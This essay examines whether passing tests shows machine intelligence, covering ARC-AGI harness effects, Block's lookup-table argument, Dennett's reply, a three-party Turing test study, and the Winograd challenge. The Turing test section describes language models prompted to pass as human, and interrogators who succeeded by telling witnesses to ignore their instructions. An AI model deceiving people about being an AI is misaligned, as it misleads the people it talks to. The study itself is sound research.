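Someone who has grasped a rule should be able to do more with it than fill in one grid. Beger, Yi and Mitchell therefore asked five models from 2026 to write a program that applies each ARC-AGI-1 rule, judge whether example pairs follow it, invent a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an answer to a possible starting grid. The three commercial models solved 84–89% of the ordinary puzzles. The five models each passed all five additional tasks on 21–58% of puzzles, and on 1–8% of 50 newly written ones.

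Part of this drop is arithmetic, because a model had to pass all five tasks, as with Kosinski's sets of eight stories. The researchers checked how much the variety of tasks mattered, using 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had previously passed everything. The model failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with five different tasks, and in 20.2% of trials with one task repeated five times. Most of these failures therefore seem to come from general unreliability rather than from an inability to use a rule in one way when the model can use it in another.

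The models also started each task in a new session, so they had to find the rule again each time, and most ran with low reasoning effort. No formal study has given the five tasks to people. The results are good evidence that a correct grid doesn't guarantee a reliable grasp of the rule, but they don't show how much more reliable people would be.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

An ARC-AGI-3 game comes with no instructions, so the player has to discover what each action does and what the goal is. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, had about 500 members of the public play the games, and reports that people can solve all of them. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people who finished the level, so it is closer to Chollet's definition than the earlier scores were. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*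 (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

In ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the record when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for the same hidden games:

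| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The best Provider Adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

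OpenAI had described the likely reason in July, after examining the failures of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It found that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results with Astra also support this explanation.

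### Whether the model or the system passed

The Provider Adapter preserves the model's own earlier thinking and contains no knowledge of the games. The people who played could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. Under the Standard conditions, a person would forget everything after each move except what was in a few notes. If the capacity being tested is learning an unfamiliar game, the Provider Adapter gives the fairer comparison with people.

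ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that it gives every company's model the same conditions, and that a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The second argument is reasonable if deciding what to remember is part of the capacity being tested. Astra's 62.7% would then reflect a real weakness, although a narrower one than being unable to learn the games.

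Both scores measure the model and harness together, but we can estimate how much each contributes by changing one and keeping the other. Changing the harness raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9%. With similar memory settings, Sol scored only 38.3%, so better memory alone doesn't produce a near-perfect score. The comparison with Sol is rough because Sol played the public games in OpenAI's own version of the harness.

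Comparing two models' scores is meaningless if their harnesses also differ. Many reports set Astra's 99.9% on the hidden games beside Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol had used the Standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7%. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its earlier coverage made the same mismatched comparison. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now distinguishes the two harnesses.

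A third harness went beyond memory by letting Astra write and run code, and Astra built maze solvers, planners and models of the games. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the people ARC Prize tested had no such help. But Astra wrote the tools itself, which is some reason to give it credit for them.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. This is the best evidence in the series that a model can learn a new task efficiently from little experience. But Chollet's definition also counts the knowledge a system brings to the task, and the score measures only experience within the game. Outsiders don't know how many similar games Astra was trained on. Its developer could have produced some of this skill by training it on such games, though it would have to be a general skill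 at working out new games, which is much closer to the target capacity than memorised answers are.

### A research programme or a retreating standard

Each time systems have come close to passing one version, ARC Prize has produced or planned another. *Summits and Goalposts* defends this practice using the philosopher Imre Lakatos's distinction between progressive and degenerating research programmes. Researchers in a progressive programme respond to an awkward result by changing their hypotheses in ways that lead to new predictions, while those in a degenerating one only explain the result away. The essay counts ARC as progressive because each version specifies a new set of abilities, such as exploration and planning in ARC-AGI-3, and a way to measure them.

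Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, ARC Prize also wrongly predicted that models would need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. It now reports that models that understand a game usually play about as efficiently as people. A group that only wanted to protect the conclusion that machines aren't intelligent would have had little reason to score efficiency.

The release of new ARC versions can be seen as a retreat from the original claim. In 2019 Chollet said that ARC could measure a human-like form of general fluid intelligence, but ARC Prize hasn't said that the systems that now do well on it have general intelligence. ARC Prize says the series is meant to measure the remaining gap between AI and general intelligence. If designers choose each new test because current models do badly on it, low scores at launch are weak evidence of how large that gap is. As long as designers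 can think of new tests of this kind, the series will also include one that machines fail.

ARC Prize said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark would not prove general intelligence, and repeated this when Astra saturated it. It adds that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

These are fair limits on what a pass shows, but they leave open what result would be enough. ARC Prize defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and no single set of games could establish that. For the next version, it is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of whether AI systems can improve themselves. When it reported Astra's scores, it had named these topics but not published a test, so the claim that ARC Prize states its next standard in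 advance is only partly true. Tests on these topics may also be harder to defend as a fair comparison with people, because ordinary people could solve the ARC-AGI-3 games, but few could improve an AI system.

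## The Turing test and the lookup-table objection

Each test discussed so far targets a particular ability, and critics have usually responded to a pass by proposing a harder item. In a conversation, the examiner can ask about anything, so philosophers have used conversation to discuss the more general question of whether any amount of the right behaviour could be sufficient for having a mind.

### Descartes and the talking machine

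In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes imagined a machine that looked and acted like a person. He accepted that it could be built to say some things, such as asking what you want when you touch it in one place and crying out in pain when you touch it in another. But he thought it could never put words together in different ways to answer whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest people can. He also thought it might do some things better than us but would fail at others, which would show that it didn't act from understanding.

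Both claims depend on a premise about how machines work. Descartes believed that a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each particular action, while reason is a "universal instrument" that helps in every situation. He thought that, in practice, no machine could hold enough parts to act well in all the circumstances of life. On this premise, flexible speech would distinguish a mind from a machine with a separate part for each response.

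Programmable computers undermined this premise. A computer can follow any procedure that can be written as instructions, without new parts, and a short program can give different replies to an unlimited number of remarks. Flexible speech is still evidence against a machine with a separate part for each reply, but no longer against machines in general. Descartes had used conversation to argue that people are not machines, but once a machine might hold a conversation, the same test became a way to ask whether a machine could think.

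### Turing's imitation game

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a question about a game. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, he considered the original question "too meaningless" to deserve discussion. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is the woman, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place. In the now-standard version, the interrogator talks to a person and a machine, and both claim to be the person.

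Turing treated passing the test as sufficient for thinking but not necessary. He knew that a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it would fail, but this didn't trouble him because he cared about what would follow if a machine passed.

He also predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. People often treat this forecast as a pass mark. At the end of the twentieth century, programs in an annual competition were still far below it, and simple lines of questioning exposed them all.

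### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argues that no amount of intelligent behaviour is enough to establish intelligence. He first points out that people are easy to fool, a weakness he thinks defenders of the test could repair. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitates a psychiatrist by looking for keywords. If a user mentions her father, it asks what else comes to mind when she thinks of him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

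Block therefore removes the judge from the definition and attacks what is left:

1. Suppose that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might say.
2. Two people can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite.
3. A huge team of programmers could in principle list every such conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might always write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
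4. A simple machine stores the list. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. After the interrogator's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth, and so on.
5. This machine can reply sensibly to anything, so according to step 1 it is intelligent. But it only matches and copies, and Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". Step 1 must therefore be false.

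Altering the test items would not help detect Block's lookup table. Researchers exposed the limits of GPT-3.5 by making the popcorn bag transparent, but Block's programmers have already written a sensible reply about the transparent bag and every other variation that fits into an hour-long test.

Someone could insist that the machine is intelligent, or accuse Block of changing the meaning of the word. Block replies with the example of a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly by using each one's moves against the other. When we learn this, we stop treating his play as a sign of intelligence, and we don't feel that we have redefined the term. So under our ordinary concept of intelligence, a performance can already mislead us, depending on how the person produced it.

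Block claims only that some processes are too simple to count as intelligent, and that looking up a stored reply is one of them. He accepts that intelligence need not work as ours does, and says it would be chauvinism to deny Martians intelligence because their minds work differently.

### The size of the table

Block himself gives a calculation that shows why nobody could build the machine. The psychologist George Miller estimated that English has about 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical sentences of 20 words. Suppose that 10<sup>15</sup> of these make sense, which Block admits is an arbitrary figure, and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. The number of conversations is then

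$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

The observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms.

The programmers could save space by storing the conversations as a branching tree, with just one reply to each thing the interrogator might say. The tree would then branch only at the interrogator's 50 sentences, which reduces the total to about 10<sup>750</sup>. But by the interrogator's sixth sentence, the tree would already need 10<sup>90</sup> replies, which is more than the number of atoms in the universe.

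Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If intelligence were the same thing as the capacity to reply sensibly, an unintelligent machine with that capacity would be a contradiction. But we can describe Block's machine without contradiction, even if it would be too large to fit in the universe.

### Dennett's reply

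Daniel Dennett objected to an early version of the argument at a conference in 1978. As Block reports it, he proposed that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly by a method whose resource needs don't grow exponentially with the length of the task. Block answers that this concedes his point, because it makes intelligence depend on what happens inside the machine. He adds that the definition may also exclude people, since our brains might use methods that work only because our problems are short enough.

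Dennett's reply is stronger as a claim about evidence. His chapter *Can Machines Think?*, first published in 1985, defends the test as a quick check that stands in for many others. He compares it with a test for great cities, which a city passes if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a certain French fish dish for lunch. A city that offers all of these will almost certainly offer much else, even though they aren't what makes it great. Likewise, Dennett thinks that anything able to survive unrestricted questioning by a determined judge could also do indefinitely many other intelligent things.

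We can put Block and Dennett's disagreement in terms of probability. A thinking subject and a complete lookup table would both pass the test, so the likelihood ratio between them is about one, and a pass doesn't favour either explanation. But the probability that we are talking to a table was effectively zero before the conversation, and it still is afterwards. The table is a counterexample to defining thinking as passing the test, but it isn't a credible explanation of any actual pass.

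So Block and Dennett can both be right. Block's argument still holds against the view that intelligence consists in behaviour, but, as Dennett argues, it doesn't follow that a hard conversation gives us no evidence of intelligence.

However, the objection about size rules out only a complete table. Block points out that a machine needs to do only as well as an ordinary person, who gets bored, misreads questions and changes the subject. He suggests that a fairly small set of stored conversations might be enough if the machine also used tricks like ELIZA's. Such a machine is a more credible alternative explanation for a pass than a complete table, though whether it would pass depends on how hard the judge tries.

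Dennett's city example has the same weakness. He observes that a small town in Montana could pass the test by hiring some musicians, a few basketball players and a chef and renting a cheap Rembrandt. The test is good evidence about cities only if nobody is trying to pass it. The town is like a pigeon that has learned only the two habits it needs to pass the mirror test.

### Jones and Bergen's experiment

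Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran Turing's test on language models and released their first results in 2025. Their paper *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026) reports results from 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited online. In each game, an interrogator had two text conversations side by side, one with another participant and one with a machine. After at most five minutes, the interrogator had to say which was the person. There were 1,023 games, and a typical conversation had eight messages.

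The researchers gave some models only a basic prompt, which told the model it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator it was human. The prompt also included the instructions given to people and some recent news. Other models got a persona prompt as well, which told them to write like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers chose this persona prompt after trying five prompts on seven models. They included ELIZA to check that interrogators could spot a weak machine.

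The table shows how often interrogators judged the machine to be the human. If they couldn't tell the difference, they would do so half the time.

| Machine | Students | Online participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
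| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The researchers then repeated the test with 15-minute conversations, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then. When the models used the persona, interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time and Llama 3.1 56% of the time. They chose ELIZA only 17% of the time.

These results are good evidence against two of the rival explanations. ELIZA's score shows that keyword tricks alone weren't enough to convince most interrogators. And if interrogators typed about four messages in a short conversation, a lookup table would, on Block's figures, need about 10<sup>60</sup> stored replies for the fourth message alone. The version of Llama 3.1 in the experiment has only 405 billion weights, far too few to store such a table, so it must have composed most of its replies.

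But composing replies is not enough for intelligence, since ELIZA also does so with a program of only a few hundred lines. The models may have passed by imitating casual conversation, which is abundant in their training text. Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the interrogators' least effective strategies, perhaps because so many people have written about these topics.

The 73% also shows that GPT-4.5 was distinguishable from a person. Reversing every verdict in those games would have identified the machine 73% of the time, so something in the conversations separated it from the people. Jones and Bergen reply that some people would also seem more human than others if two of them competed. That is a fair defence of calling the result a pass, but it means the interrogators compared each witness with their own idea of a human being, and the model fitted that idea better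 than real people did.

### What the persona prompt changed

A persona prompt with instructions about character and style raised GPT-4.5's score from 36% to 73%, which turned a fail into a pass, much as training did for the pigeons. The prompt changed the system less than training would have, because GPT-4.5's weights were the same in both conditions.

Jones and Bergen argue that this doesn't undermine the pass. Every machine needs some instructions, and without a prompt a language model would fail trivially, by saying it was an AI. A developer could also train the same behaviour into the model, which would hardly change what the result means. Turing himself expected pretence, writing that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic because perfect accuracy would give it away.

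They are right if the target capacity is passing for human, since GPT-4.5 did that when instructed to play a certain character. If the target capacity is intelligence, the prompt is a bigger problem, because those instructions are unlikely to have made the model much more intelligent. Most of the difference between 36% and 73% must therefore reflect something else. With the basic prompt, an intelligent model may have scored low because it lacked the information it needed to sound like a participant, but in that case the test mostly measured whether it had that information.

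Other comparisons in the study support this. A good test of intelligence should separate strong systems from weak ones. With the basic prompt, however, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, which is far worse at every kind of reasoning. In the longer test, GPT-5 scored only about four points higher than Llama 3.1, a much weaker model released a year earlier.

The interrogators' methods help explain why it didn't. Dennett had unrestricted questioning in mind, but the interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They based their verdicts more often on a witness's style than on what it knew. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect of an AI.

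Jones and Bergen say that simple tricks can't be the whole explanation, because the machine had to seem more human than the real person beside it. This doesn't follow if interrogators mainly judged style, because then a machine could win by having a more convincing style. It must also keep up a coherent conversation, which ELIZA can't do. To find out how much more it needs, researchers could give the same persona to a series of models from very weak to very strong. If all the models above some low level of ability passed equally often, a pass would be evidence of little more than fluent conversation in the right style.

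Whether a model passes also depends on the pass mark. With the basic prompt, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 as the human more than 30% of the time overall, enough to fulfil Turing's forecast, but neither model quite reached 30% among the students. In 2014 the organisers of a contest declared that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed after it fooled a third of the judges. Its persona was a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, which excused its ignorance and poor English. The persona of an introverted 19-year-old similarly excuses short answers. Jones and Bergen suggest giving the human participants the persona instructions as well, which would be a useful control.

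They also propose tests with expert interrogators, rewards for correct verdicts, practice with feedback, and conversations of an hour or more. The interrogators who did best typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its instructions, though few tried either. An interrogator who did this routinely would exclude more rivals, but such tactics may reveal only that the witness is a language model, not whether it is intelligent.

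### The cascade of evidence

In February 2026 four researchers at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that current language models have general intelligence. Their paper, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), doesn't rely on the Turing test alone. Erika Johnson, writing for the university, describes their "cascade" of increasingly demanding evidence. The first level includes basic literacy and adequate conversation, and the second includes gold medals at academic olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The third requires revolutionary discoveries, which very few people ever make. The researchers think the leading models have reached the first two levels, and that we credit people with general intelligence on weaker evidence.

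One argument that language models have general intelligence is an inference to the best explanation. No single test is decisive, but its proponents think general intelligence best explains the whole pattern of results. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they point out that we infer other people's understanding from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.

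The cascade is much stronger evidence than the Turing test against some rival explanations. A casual style doesn't help with an olympiad problem, and a system that could do only one thing well would not succeed across so many fields. But the model may pass test after test because developers have trained it on large numbers of similar problems in every field. A further test adds support only if a model trained that way would fail it. Chen and colleagues' conclusion therefore depends on whether such training could explain success on so wide a range of tasks, including new ones.

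Some of their replies to objections would also apply to Block's machine. They answer the objection that language models have no world model by arguing that having one requires only the ability to say what would happen if circumstances differed. A complete lookup table could produce those answers too. So this ability may be good evidence of a world model, but having one must require something more.

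In a comment on the Daily Nous post, the philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a different objection. We can normally tell at a glance that the fruit in a shop grew on a plant. If we knew that many people had been making convincing imitations, a glance would no longer be enough, even though the fruit would look the same. Maudlin thinks we should treat conversation the same way. We know that other people have brains like ours and grew up as we did, which is legitimate evidence about how they produce their answers. We also know that engineers built language models to produce human-like text.

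This is a good reason not to interpret a model's behaviour exactly as we would a person's. Like a pigeon's training history, it affects which rival explanations are credible before the test, but it doesn't determine how credible they should be now. Maudlin adds that language models prove an unintelligent system can produce good answers without being larger than the universe, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

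### Objections in *Nature*

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus expand a reply they published in *Nature*. They say that developers increasingly train models on benchmarks or on material that closely resembles them, so high scores may not carry over to real work. They also accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the original meaning of "artificial general intelligence".

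Their more philosophical objection is that different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs that contained people, even among photographs they had never seen. Nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people. Their success with new photographs showed that they hadn't just memorised the old ones, but they could still have learned something narrow about how people look.

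Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a closer parallel, a study of language models that some of them also worked on. The models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers, even when the researchers had pointed out the uncertainty.

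This finding is useful, but it counts against their own claim that similar behaviour gives no insight into whether the underlying process supports general intelligence. The study found a difference in process by looking at more behaviour, namely how confidence changed with the evidence. This result supports better behavioural tests rather than the view that behaviour is uninformative.

Their case that benchmark scores mislead depends on narrow training remaining a credible explanation of those scores. They list real failings, such as poor reliability and dependence on people to set up tasks and correct mistakes, which are evidence that success on tests hasn't always carried over beyond the tests. But these claims are about models at a particular time and may not hold for newer ones. For example, they say that models generalise poorly to new situations, but several months later GPT-6 Astra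 played the unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games efficiently, which is some evidence against this.

In *AI and the human mind*, a separate letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that Chen and colleagues compare two things that aren't alike. We don't fully understand how human minds work, and we have no explanation for intelligent human behaviour other than intelligence. But we do know that a language model predicts tokens by a statistical method that people designed, and Vannacci thinks this explains its behaviour without any need for intelligence. To establish that a machine has general intelligence, he says, we would need evidence that its known mechanism can't fully account for what it does.

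No physical system could easily meet this standard. If neuroscientists explained everything people do in terms of brain cells, we wouldn't conclude that people had never been intelligent. Vannacci could reply that the word "intelligence" gets its meaning from human intelligence, but then having a complete mechanical explanation can't be what disqualifies the machine.

"It predicts tokens" is also too vague to be a rival explanation. It describes what developers trained the model to do, and a model might do this by repeating common phrases, retrieving similar text or working out what a character in a story believes. These methods lead to different results on altered items, so we can't predict from that statement alone how a model will do on them. Researchers who have looked inside models, such as Prakash and colleagues, have found mechanisms that nobody designed and that the training objective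 doesn't describe.

### Cappelen and Dever's defence

The philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2025) had already criticised this kind of argument in *Going Whole Hog*. They call its simplest form the "Just an X" fallacy, in which someone describes a language model as autocomplete and concludes that it is nothing more. The same reasoning would imply that a hundred-dollar bill is just dyed cotton and linen, when it is also worth a hundred dollars.

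Vannacci makes a more careful claim, that the mechanism explains everything the model does. Cappelen and Dever reply to such claims with a dilemma. If what the model does includes understanding and answering questions, an explanation in terms of text prediction would explain how it understands, not show that it doesn't. If it doesn't include them, the sceptic has assumed the conclusion. They add that nobody yet knows how to explain all of a model's relevant behaviour in terms of text prediction.

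The second half of the dilemma overlooks that a sceptic can describe the behaviour neutrally, as producing certain strings of text, and then ask which explanation makes those strings most likely. Pfungst didn't assume that Hans couldn't add when he showed that the questioner's movements were enough to produce the taps. But he had to specify the movements and show that they controlled the answer, which is much more than Vannacci does.

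Cappelen and Dever go further than Chen and colleagues and conclude that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires and knowledge. They start from ordinary observations, such as ChatGPT understanding a question about the capital of France. They argue that mental abilities form a connected network, so a system that understands and answers questions must also have the others.

An argument that starts from the observation that a model understands is open to challenge if another explanation of its replies is still credible. Visitors to von Osten's courtyard could equally have said they observed that Hans understood the question about two fifths and a half. Language models have one advantage over Hans, because their replies don't depend on someone in the room who knows the answer. But there are other reasons to question the observation. For example, some models correctly said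 what a character knew and then predicted that she would act as if she knew something else.

The argument depends even more on the inference from one ability to the rest. That inference works well for people, but the evidence that these abilities also occur together in language models is mixed. If they don't, observing that ChatGPT understood a question supports a much weaker conclusion than that it has a complete mind.

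Cappelen and Dever also warn against treating poor performance as evidence that a system has no mind. Children make things up, and adults remember events that never happened, but we don't doubt that they think. This is a sound objection to dismissing a model because of one ridiculous answer, but failures can still be evidence for narrower claims. The mistakes that Lake and Baroni's network made with "turn left" were good evidence that it hadn't learned the rule, though they didn't settle whether a network could have a mind.

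## When a passed test may fairly be set aside

People who reject a test after a machine passes it usually did not design the test. But two designers of the Winograd Schema Challenge later helped to explain why passing it meant less than they had hoped.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge as an alternative to the Turing test. A program can get through a conversation by joking or changing the subject, so he wanted questions that have definite answers and are easy for people. One of the best known is what "it" refers to in the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The answer is the trophy. Each sentence has a twin that differs by a word or two and has the other answer. If we change "big" to "small", the answer is the suitcase. Levesque named the challenge after Terry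 Winograd, who had published a similar pair of sentences in the early 1970s.

Levesque developed the idea with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern. They wanted to exclude programs that choose an answer by word association, without any knowledge of how trophies fit into suitcases. A program that always chooses "trophy" will get exactly one of the twins right. It could do better by linking the changed word to one of the nouns, so the designers looked for words that go equally well with both, as "big" and "small" do with trophies and suitcases.

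Programs did badly for several years, and the best entry in a 2016 contest with similar pronoun problems got 58% right. In 2019 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues released WinoGrande, about 44,000 problems of the same kind written by online workers. The language model RoBERTa, after fine-tuning on these, got 90.1% of the original challenge right.

Vid Kocijan, Davis, Morgenstern and two colleagues reviewed this history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023). They accepted that machines had beaten the test but did not credit them with common sense.

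By then Paul Trichelair and colleagues had found that word association helps after all in 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People repair roofs much more often than trees. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues argued that researchers should give credit only when a model answers both twin sentences correctly. Guessing gets half of the sentences right on average but only a quarter of the pairs, and a program that always prefers the same noun gets half of the sentences and none of the pairs. Under this scoring, popular language models that had not been trained on such problems did no better than chance.

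Elazar and colleagues concluded that most of the progress had come from fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models may still have had common sense, because practice might have helped them use knowledge they already had. But training on 44,000 problems could also have taught them regularities in how people write such problems, and a high score fits both explanations. Kocijan and colleagues were therefore justified in not crediting the models with common sense. The findings are weak evidence about current models, because they concern models from 2021 or earlier.

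### The charge of shifting standards

A defender of AI might say, less kindly, that researchers set a test, machines passed it, and the researchers then decided it had been the wrong test. In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro finds the same response to machines that mastered chess and Go, passed professional exams and won medals at mathematical olympiads.

The trap in his title begins when someone has already decided that a certain kind of thing can't have an ability. The thing then behaves in a way that would count as evidence of the ability in anyone else, and the person keeps the original view by redescribing the behaviour as imitation, memorisation or pattern-matching.

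Gilestro's main historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston who began writing accomplished poetry in her early teens. In 1772 printers there refused to publish her because they did not believe she had written the poems. Eighteen prominent Bostonians then signed a statement that she had, which answered the specific rival explanation that someone else was the author. Thomas Jefferson nevertheless wrote of her that religion "could not produce a poet". As Gilestro reads him, Jefferson named no fault that better poems could have corrected. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing only the form of the argument, not the moral situations.

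He also gives an example from his own field, insect cognition. In a 2017 experiment, bumblebees watched a demonstrator move a ball to a target for a sugar reward. They then rolled the closest ball instead of the more distant one they had seen moved, so they were not just copying. He complains that sceptics respond to each such finding by insisting that some simple rule must explain it.

Gilestro offers seven questions for identifying the trap:

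| Test | Question for the sceptic |
|---|---|
| Falsifiability | What evidence would change your mind? |
| Invisible absence | Is the missing quality one that nobody could observe? |
| Ontological precedence | Does your conclusion follow just from what kind of thing this is? |
| Consistency | Would you apply the same standard to people? |
| Goal-post | Did your criteria change after a system met them? |
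| Mechanism | Are you objecting to how it works instead of what it does? |
| Contamination | Does learning from examples disqualify a machine but not a student? |

He thinks a sceptic who fails the test of falsifiability, invisible absence or ontological precedence is in the trap. The other four tests give weaker signs, because revising one benchmark or raising one worry about contamination may be reasonable. They count against a sceptic who uses such objections to dismiss every result.

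Gilestro's clearest modern example is the philosopher Luciano Floridi. As Gilestro reconstructs Floridi's argument, intelligence requires processing meanings, and language models process only the form of text, so they are not intelligent. If nothing a model does could show that it processes meanings, no test result could refute the argument. Gilestro says he would withdraw this criticism if Floridi or a defender described a finding that would show that a model processes meanings.

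He then asks sceptics to suppose that models go on improving until they match or exceed human experts on new kinds of problem, and that researchers find ever richer representations inside them. At what point would the sceptics concede that this isn't mimicry? They must describe, before seeing the result, a test that somebody could run and that would count equally for a person or an animal.

An argument from probability supports the challenge. Suppose that "real understanding" makes no difference to what a system does or to what researchers find inside it. Every result is then equally likely with or without it, so the likelihood ratio is always one and no result should change anyone's belief about whether the system has it. This is a strong objection to a quality that could never make any difference, but many sceptics mean something else. For example, a model with common sense should do well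 on tasks other than Winograd schemas, so a sceptic who doubts that a model has common sense can say which tasks it should fail.

### Problems with deciding in advance

Demanding an answer in advance would exclude some good objections. Five years after the original paper on babies and wooden shapes, a second group of researchers pointed out the bounce. They could not have listed it beforehand, but it was reasonable to check, and they did so in a new version of the experiment.

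Announcing a criterion also gives developers something to train on. Levesque set out a test that anyone could run and that people pass easily. Years later, a model passed it after training on thousands of similar problems. A sceptic who announces a criterion should therefore state how a system may be trained as well as what score it must reach.

Gilestro might reply that people prepare too. Nobody asks a mathematician to prove that she never met a similar problem as a student. But examiners do care whether a student has seen the exam paper, and Gilestro accepts checks of this kind. He objects only to people who blame contamination for every success without checking for it. Contamination is least credible as an explanation when nobody had solved the problem before. In a 2026 study, an AI system built on Google's Gemini attempted 700 open conjectures from a database of Paul Erdős's problems,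 and mathematicians verified five apparently new solutions. The researchers also searched the system's reasoning for signs that it had borrowed from existing work.

Different standards for people and machines can be fair if different alternative explanations for their success are credible. Gilestro criticises a study by Loru and colleagues in which six language models agreed with expert ratings of news sources 85–97% of the time, while people without expertise did no better than chance. The researchers called the models' success an illusion of knowledge. Although this sounds like a double standard, the models may have read a great deal about the sources' reputations, which would explain their scores without any skill at judging an unfamiliar source. A test on newly founded outlets would help to settle this and would be equally fair to people.

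Gilestro does not think all scepticism is a trap. He accepts doubts about whether a model's words connect to perception and action, whether it has goals of its own, and whether benchmarks merely reward fluency, if the sceptic treats them as questions that evidence could settle.

### Why a merely possible rival is not enough

A clever critic can think of another explanation for almost any result. Halina (2015), in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, uses the philosopher Deborah Mayo's account of severe tests to argue that being able to think of one is not enough to dismiss the evidence that animals understand what others see or intend.

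She starts from the idea that a result can fit a claim without supporting it. Suppose a runner weighs 50 kilograms on the same scale before and after a marathon. This supports the claim that the runner lost no more than five kilograms. It also fits the claim that the runner lost no more than half a kilogram. But if the scale registers only changes of a kilogram or more, it could have given the same reading even if that second claim were false.

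Halina thinks that sceptics about animal minds are like someone using this scale. In one experiment, researchers predicted that chimpanzees would prefer to steal food from a competitor through an opaque tunnel rather than a transparent one. If the chimpanzees had shown no preference, this would have counted against the claim that they understand seeing, but not against the sceptics' view that they follow rules about behaviour, because sceptics fit their view to the result afterwards, whether it is positive or negative.

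This shows that the experiments don't support the sceptics' view. It is less clear whether they support the claim that chimpanzees understand seeing. Halina says that so many successful predictions would be unlikely if that claim were false, but they might be quite likely if the chimpanzees instead had well-practised rules about competitors and barriers.

Halina answers that a rival explanation deserves attention only if it has some independent support. In an earlier experiment, low-ranking chimpanzees avoided food that a dominant one had seen. Critics suggested that the dominant had scared them by approaching the food. This was a serious objection, because researchers already knew how subordinates react to dominants. Heyes made a weaker objection about ravens, suggesting that seeing a competitor may remind a raven where food is hidden and that a barrier may prevent this. According to Halina,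 Heyes cited no study showing that barriers typically have this effect on ravens.

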